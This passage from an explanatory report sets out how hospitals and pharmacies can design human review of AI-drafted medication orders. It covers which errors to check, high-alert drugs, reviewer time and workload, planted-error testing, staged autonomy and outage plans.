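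These results conflict less than they seem to. People who have already decided are less likely to change their minds, which hurts when the machine is right and helps when it is wrong. When the review is meant to catch the machine's errors, as when a pharmacist verifies an agent's order, the person should therefore decide first. The machine also needs to work independently of the person's answer. In Everett's trial, the AI partly copied the clinicians when they answered first. Its list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

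Reviewers also need enough time to read the patient's record. No experiment here establishes how long that takes for a medicine order, but pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic typically spent ten seconds on common orders, which would not be enough to read a chart.

The power to refuse has been tested least. Participants in these experiments could usually reject the machine's answer with a click, and nobody was waiting for the medicine or annoyed by the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that automation bias seems to vary with accountability as well as with the task and the interface. On a ward, refusing an order can mean finding a busy doctor and delaying a dose. The nurse at UCSF had doubts about the 38½ tablets but gave them rather than disturb the head nurse.

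## Setting up human checks: which cases, how many, and by whom

A hospital or pharmacy that automates its medication work can't have a person check everything carefully. It has to choose what people check, how much time they get, and how to find out whether they still notice mistakes. The procedure starts with the possible errors, because the right check depends on what could go wrong and who could still notice it.

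### List the errors and what could still catch them

The first step is to find every place where software already makes or suggests a decision. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *PDA becomes latest pharmacy body to publish AI guidance* (2026) reports that the Pharmacists' Defence Association, a British body, tells pharmacists to do this. This step matters because a software update can add an AI feature that nobody in the pharmacy asked for.

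The next task is to list the errors possible at each step and the later checkpoints where each could be detected. A checkpoint counts only if the information available there would expose the error, so a bedside scan is not a check on a wrong order.

For outpatients, the last person to check the medication will often be the patient. *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020* covers 19,550 errors, of which patients or their relatives found 57% and pharmacy staff 30%. The register holds only errors that somebody noticed, so it doesn't show what share of all errors patients catch. But a pharmacy that drops a human check is clearly relying on patients to catch errors.

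The next step is to rank the errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez (2026) propose that human review should increase with the severity of the possible harm, how hard it is to reverse, and how complex the treatment is to monitor. They present this as a proposal not yet tested prospectively. Who can check for an error also depends on whether the record contains the fact that would reveal it.

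| Possible error | Later check that could see it | Harm, and whether staff can undo it | Is the needed fact in the record? | Person's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent orders too much of a blood thinner | Pharmacist | Severe; only partly | Usually | Approve before release |
| Agent orders potassium from an old result | Nurse, perhaps | Severe; often not | Not until the laboratory posts the new one | Approve before release, with a rule that blocks old results |
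| AI restarts heart drugs that a frail patient chose to stop | Patient | Can be severe; partly | Often not | Make the decision |
| Machine mislabels a batch of tablets | Anyone who knows the tablet | Depends on the drug; not once swallowed | No, only on the original bottle | Approve the first packets |
| AI renews a mild skin cream the patient no longer needs | Patient or pharmacist | Slight; yes | Partly | Review a sample later |
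| Robot picks the wrong strength | Bedside scan | Depends on the drug; yes, until the dose is given | Yes | Handle the exceptions |

A person should approve an order before release when an error could do severe harm before anyone could reverse it. When the record lacks a fact needed for the check, the check should go to someone who can get it, such as a nurse at the bedside or a doctor who will ask the patient. Review after release suits errors that cause harm slowly. Having people check only the cases the software flags is reasonable when the software can reliably detect that something is wrong, as when a barcode doesn't match.

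### Drugs that always need prior approval

Published lists of high-alert medicines are a good starting point for deciding which AI-drafted orders a person must always approve. ISMP's *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024) defines them as drugs with a heightened risk of significant harm when someone uses them in error, whether or not errors are more common with these drugs than with others. NABP, the association of US pharmacy boards, says ISMP updated its list after surveying 100 practitioners.

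One addition was injected tranexamic acid, which reduces bleeding. Staff sometimes mistake its vial for one of anaesthetic. According to ISMP, about half of patients die when staff accidentally inject the drug around the spinal cord.

Hospitals then adapt the list. SUNY Downstate's *High Alert Medications List* (2025) includes blood thinners, insulin, opioids, chemotherapy, paralysing drugs and concentrated potassium. The New York hospital has added several entries, such as mannitol, a diuretic that also reduces swelling in the brain. Canada has one list for all care settings, and a University of Calgary summary recommends that organisations adapt it to their needs.

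Some US hospitals that use automatic verification already send high-alert orders to a pharmacist, according to Pharmacy Times (2025).

A list of high-risk drugs is not enough for an AI system, however, because the danger can also come from the patient or the decision. SUNY Downstate's list has no antibiotics, so it would not have covered the antibiotic overdose at UCSF. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues would also bar AI from independently starting, stopping or substantially changing antimicrobials, drugs that suppress the immune system, children's doses and treatment in pregnancy. They would also bar it from independently withdrawing medicines from frail older people, a risk that no list of dangerous drugs would catch. A hospital should also require human approval for an unusually large dose of any drug.

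In a community pharmacy, the approval can take place at the counter. According to APhA's *Targeted Medication Safety Best Practices for Community Pharmacy*, ISMP recommends an electronic stop in the sales register for oral methotrexate, so that a pharmacist reviews every prescription for it with the patient or a relative. The check is well placed because the patient may know whether the doctor intended weekly or daily doses.

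### Three ways to spend 42 hours

Suppose AI drafts 5,000 orders a day in a large hospital. Reviewing each for 30 seconds would take about 42 pharmacist-hours. In the same time, the pharmacists could review the riskiest 20% for two and a half minutes each, or a random 10% for five minutes each.

To compare these plans, assume that:

- 1% of orders, or 50 a day, contain a serious error;
- pharmacists catch 40% of the errors they look at in 30 seconds, 70% in two and a half minutes and 80% in five;
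- the riskiest fifth of orders contains 70% of the errors;
- all reviews happen before release, and no later check catches what the pharmacists miss.

These numbers are invented, and the last assumption is pessimistic. Under them,

errors reaching patients = 50 × (1 − share of errors in the reviewed orders × share of those that pharmacists catch)

| Errors reaching patients per day | Everything, 30 seconds | Riskiest fifth, 2½ minutes | Random 10%, 5 minutes |
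|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 30 | 25.5 | 46 |
| Riskiest fifth contains only 40% of errors | 30 | 36 | 46 |
| Quick review catches 60% | 20 | 25.5 | 46 |
| Quick review catches 5% | 47.5 | 25.5 | 46 |
| Errors are twice as common | 60 | 51 | 92 |

The ranking depends on how well the hospital can pick out risky orders and how much a pharmacist notices in 30 seconds, not on the error rate. With the starting catch rates, reviewing the riskiest fifth of orders is better only if that fifth contains more than 57% of the errors (0.4 ÷ 0.7).

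That may be hard to achieve. The Mayo Clinic's rules would have held 44% of orders for a pharmacist, including 61% of the orders that someone changed or stopped. If the same rules held only a fifth of orders, they would presumably catch fewer of these. But Mayo tested only ten common drugs, and risky orders may be easier to pick out across a whole hospital.

Choosing high-risk patients for human checks looks less promising than choosing high-risk orders. In *Doctor, would it surprise you if there were prescribing errors*, a specialist team at a Dutch hospital found errors affecting 279 of 387 patients (72%). When errors affect that many patients, a list of high-risk patients will either be very long or miss most of the errors.

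The ranking can also change if the hospital weighs errors by the harm they could cause. Suppose five of the 50 errors could kill, and the riskiest fifth of cases contains only 40% of all errors but 90% of the deadly ones. Reviewing only that fifth lets 36 errors through, compared with 30 for the quick review of everything. But it lets through about two deadly errors a day instead of three, and most hospitals would accept that exchange.

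Under the Joint Commission's rules, US hospitals can't leave the other four-fifths of orders unread, but they can give more time to the riskiest orders. Ninety seconds for each order in the riskiest fifth leaves 15 seconds for each of the others.

The 42-hour estimate is also too low for planning staffing. If 2% of orders need a five-minute call to the doctor, the calls add more than eight hours. If 30% of orders involve high-alert drugs, reviewing each of these orders for two and a half minutes would take 62.5 hours by itself. The hospital could reserve the longer review for new drugs and changed doses, and check unchanged repeat orders more quickly as long as the patient's test results haven't changed.

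### What a 10% sample finds

The random sample did badly at stopping errors, but it is the only one of the three plans that gives an unbiased estimate of the errors in all orders. A hospital can add a small random sample to another plan to get this estimate. Checking fifty orders a day at five minutes each takes about four hours.

Sampling detects common faults quickly. If a service handles 1,000 renewals a month and a software update causes errors in 5% of them, a 10% sample will contain about five of the faulty renewals in the first month.

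Sampling is a slow way to find rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, reviewers will find one in the sample about every ten months, and only after the prescription has gone out. In those ten months, about nine others will fall outside the sample, and there is more than a one-in-three chance that reviewers will find none. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error in the sample. If they recognise only half, the average wait is 20 months.

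Doubling the sample only halves the wait to find a rare error. A better way to find rare errors is to search every renewal for later signs of trouble, such as a hospital admission or a kidney test that no longer fits the dose. That search could alert a doctor while the patient is still taking the drug.

### Give reviewers the patient's data and enough time

The reviewer's screen should show the diagnosis, weight, allergies, other medicines and laboratory results with their dates, all taken from the record, not the AI's summary. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues also want the system to list missing facts that could change its recommendation, such as whether the patient is pregnant. This may be the AI's most useful addition, because people easily overlook missing information. For the most dangerous orders, the pharmacist can enter an expected dose before seeing the AI's.

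All this takes time, so the hospital has to limit the number of orders per reviewer. Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely* describes a hospital study that compared verification errors with workload.

| Orders verified per shift | Errors per 100 shifts |
|---|---|
| 100–200 | 2.58 |
| 201–400 | 8.44 |
| More than 400 | 11.11 |

A pharmacist who handles more orders has more chances to make a mistake, so some increase in errors is inevitable. But errors more than tripled when orders doubled from 150 to 300, so the rate per order probably rose too. There is no clear sign of a further rise above 400 orders. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* explains that the errors came from voluntary reports, so these figures are probably too low.

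A limit of 400 orders per shift is therefore a rough guide at best, but it more than doubles the staffing needed. The 42 hours of reading would fit into just over five eight-hour shifts, while 5,000 orders at 400 per shift require 13 pharmacist shifts.

Trained technicians can do much of the matching, but questions of judgement need a pharmacist or a doctor. The pharmacist does not always have to be the ward's usual specialist. *Resolution rate of prescribing errors (2025)* found that 94.4% of errors were resolved after advice from a specialised hospital pharmacist and 91.9% after advice from a substitute, a difference that could be due to chance. The study covered only errors that a pharmacist had already noticed, so substitutes may still notice fewer. Resolution rates were also relatively low at weekends, so a hospital planning weekend cover should make sure that reviewers can reach a prescriber.

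### Test reviewers with planted errors

The most direct way to measure a reviewer is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds. *Detection and correct handling of prescribing errors in Dutch hospital pharmacies* (Beex-Oosterhuis, de Vogel and colleagues, 2013) tested 57 hospital pharmacies this way. An expert panel wrote medication records for invented patients and put 40 errors in them, including wrong doses, duplicate drugs, drug interactions, and drugs that were unsafe for the patient's condition. The panel also decided in advance how staff should handle each error.

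Pharmacists and technicians found 59% of the errors and handled 57% correctly, so nearly all the failures were errors they didn't notice. Pharmacies did somewhat better if their technicians were qualified or followed protocols.

The workload study found a more reassuring rate of 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders, and Pharmacy Times quotes a comment that verification was "remarkably safe". Both this result and the Dutch one can be true, because the workload study counted reported misses among all orders, most of which were fine, while the Dutch test shows what happens when an order is wrong.

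The Dutch test has since become a regular service, which Beex-Oosterhuis and de Vogel (2024) describe in *National monitor for the quality of medication surveillance*. Every three months, the organisers email each pharmacy two test patients, and the pharmacy has a month to report the errors. Feedback follows after two months. About 55% of Dutch hospital pharmacies take part.

Staff know that these patients are invented, and the 2013 panel chose clear-cut errors, so 59% is probably higher than the rate in a normal queue. A hospital can get a more realistic figure by putting test patients into the live queue. Staff should know that the tests exist but not which cases they are, and the system must prevent anyone from dispensing the orders.

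The planted errors should resemble the ones an AI would make, such as a correct calculation from an old result or a plan that omits a needed drug. Some test orders should contain no error, to show how often reviewers object needlessly.

A few test cases won't give a reliable detection rate. Two test patients a quarter, with four or five errors each, come to about 36 errors a year. A pharmacy that found 59% of them could have a true rate from about 43% to 75%. In a hospital with 5,000 orders a day, planting one error per 1,000 orders would give about 150 a month. That is enough to estimate the department's rate to within about eight percentage points, but not enough to judge each pharmacist every month.

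### Signs that a check has become a formality

If reviewers almost never refuse an order, either the AI is very good or the reviewers have stopped checking. Refusal rates vary widely between services, and no single rate is right for every hospital. Pharmacists at a Chinese internet hospital turned back 81,152 of 552,121 prescriptions (15%), according to *Implementation and evaluation of whole-course-based Internet Hospital Outpatient Pharmacy Services*.

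A human check can find few errors because it misses many, so a low error rate alone doesn't show that the software hardly needs checking. In *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control*, pharmacists at a Chinese centre that prepares infusions rechecked prescriptions that software had approved. They judged 0.24% improper under the old arrangement and 1.00% under a reorganised one, with nearly 40,000 prescriptions in each group. If the two groups were alike, the old check missed at least three-quarters of the improper prescriptions.

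Planted errors help to explain a falling refusal rate. If reviewers still find as many of them as before, the AI has probably improved, but if they find fewer, the check is failing.

Seconds per case can give an earlier warning, but an average leaves out too much. More useful measures are how many orders a reviewer approved too quickly to have opened the laboratory results, and whether the reviewer spent longer on high-alert drugs than on laxatives. A reviewer who spends eight seconds on each type of order is probably not reviewing either type. Time alone is weak evidence, though, because an order can stay open while the pharmacist answers the telephone.

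The usual remedy should be fewer cases or a better screen. Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues warn that review becomes a formality unless staff have time, information, training and the institution's support when they overrule the system. If managers use the planted errors to punish people, staff will focus on spotting the tests. Becker's Hospital Review's *15 hospital best practices for medication safety* lists "good catch" programmes and more reporting of near misses among ISMP's recommendations for 2026–2027. Such a programme could naturally recognise pharmacists who refuse bad AI orders.

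### Widen autonomy one drug class at a time

At first, a person should approve everything a new system drafts before anyone acts on it. The hospital can switch a class of low-risk drugs to review afterward once the results meet a threshold it set in advance.

Suppose the threshold for renewing mild skin creams is fewer than one serious error per 1,000 renewals. By the rule of three, showing this requires about 3,000 reviews without a serious error. But if the reviewers catch only 59% of planted errors, they need about 5,100 clean reviews to show the same thing. Blood thinners would need their own count, but under the rules above they would keep prior approval whatever the result.

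A hospital has no basis for removing human approval unless it can measure an AI tool's errors, and many hospitals may not be able to do so yet. According to HCN's *ASHP Statement on Artificial Intelligence in Pharmacy*, only 37% of health systems report being ready to validate AI tools.

The hospital should decide what will make it withdraw autonomy before it grants any. For a class with 1,000 renewals a month and a 10% sample, it could investigate every serious error and go back to requiring human approval before each renewal after two such errors within three months, or after one that harmed a patient. If the true rate of serious errors is still one in 1,000, the two-error rule will cause a false alarm in about 4% of quarters. If the rate rises to one in 100, the rule will catch the increase within a quarter about 80% of the time.

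By then about 30 patients will have received a bad renewal, so the hospital shouldn't rely on the sample alone. Prior approval should also return automatically when the developer changes the model, when the hospital changes a data source, or when reviewers miss more planted errors than before. If a patient or dispensing pharmacist complains, the hospital should search for similar cases the same day.

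Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues argue that pharmacists who oversee an AI system need the authority to restrict or halt it. A hospital should name a pharmacist with that authority for every shift, because a committee that meets monthly can't act in time to stop a bad order.

### Plan for outages

When the AI stops completely, everyone notices, and the main problem is staffing. If 5,000 orders arrive evenly through the day, a four-hour outage affects about 830. Reviewing these for 30 seconds each takes about seven hours of work, so the hospital would need nearly two extra pharmacists for the whole outage. It needs to know whom it would call and which orders can wait. Urgent first doses and high-alert drugs come before vitamins and routine renewals.

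A partial failure is more dangerous than a complete one because the work seems to continue as normal. If the laboratory connection fails, an agent may keep ordering potassium based on yesterday's results. When a data source is out of date, the system should stop drafting orders that depend on it and tell staff why.

Staff also need a way to work without the record system, including a recent copy of each patient's medicines, allergies and results, and they should practise using it. Pharmacists who have spent a year only approving AI drafts may be slow at reviewing orders from scratch. Regularly working shifts without the AI helps them keep that skill and shows how many orders the department can handle on its own.

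Before an agent resumes after a failure, a pharmacist should compare its unfinished actions with what staff ordered and gave in the meantime. The agent may have placed an order just before the failure without receiving confirmation, and a doctor may then have ordered the same drug on paper. Without the check, the patient could get both doses.
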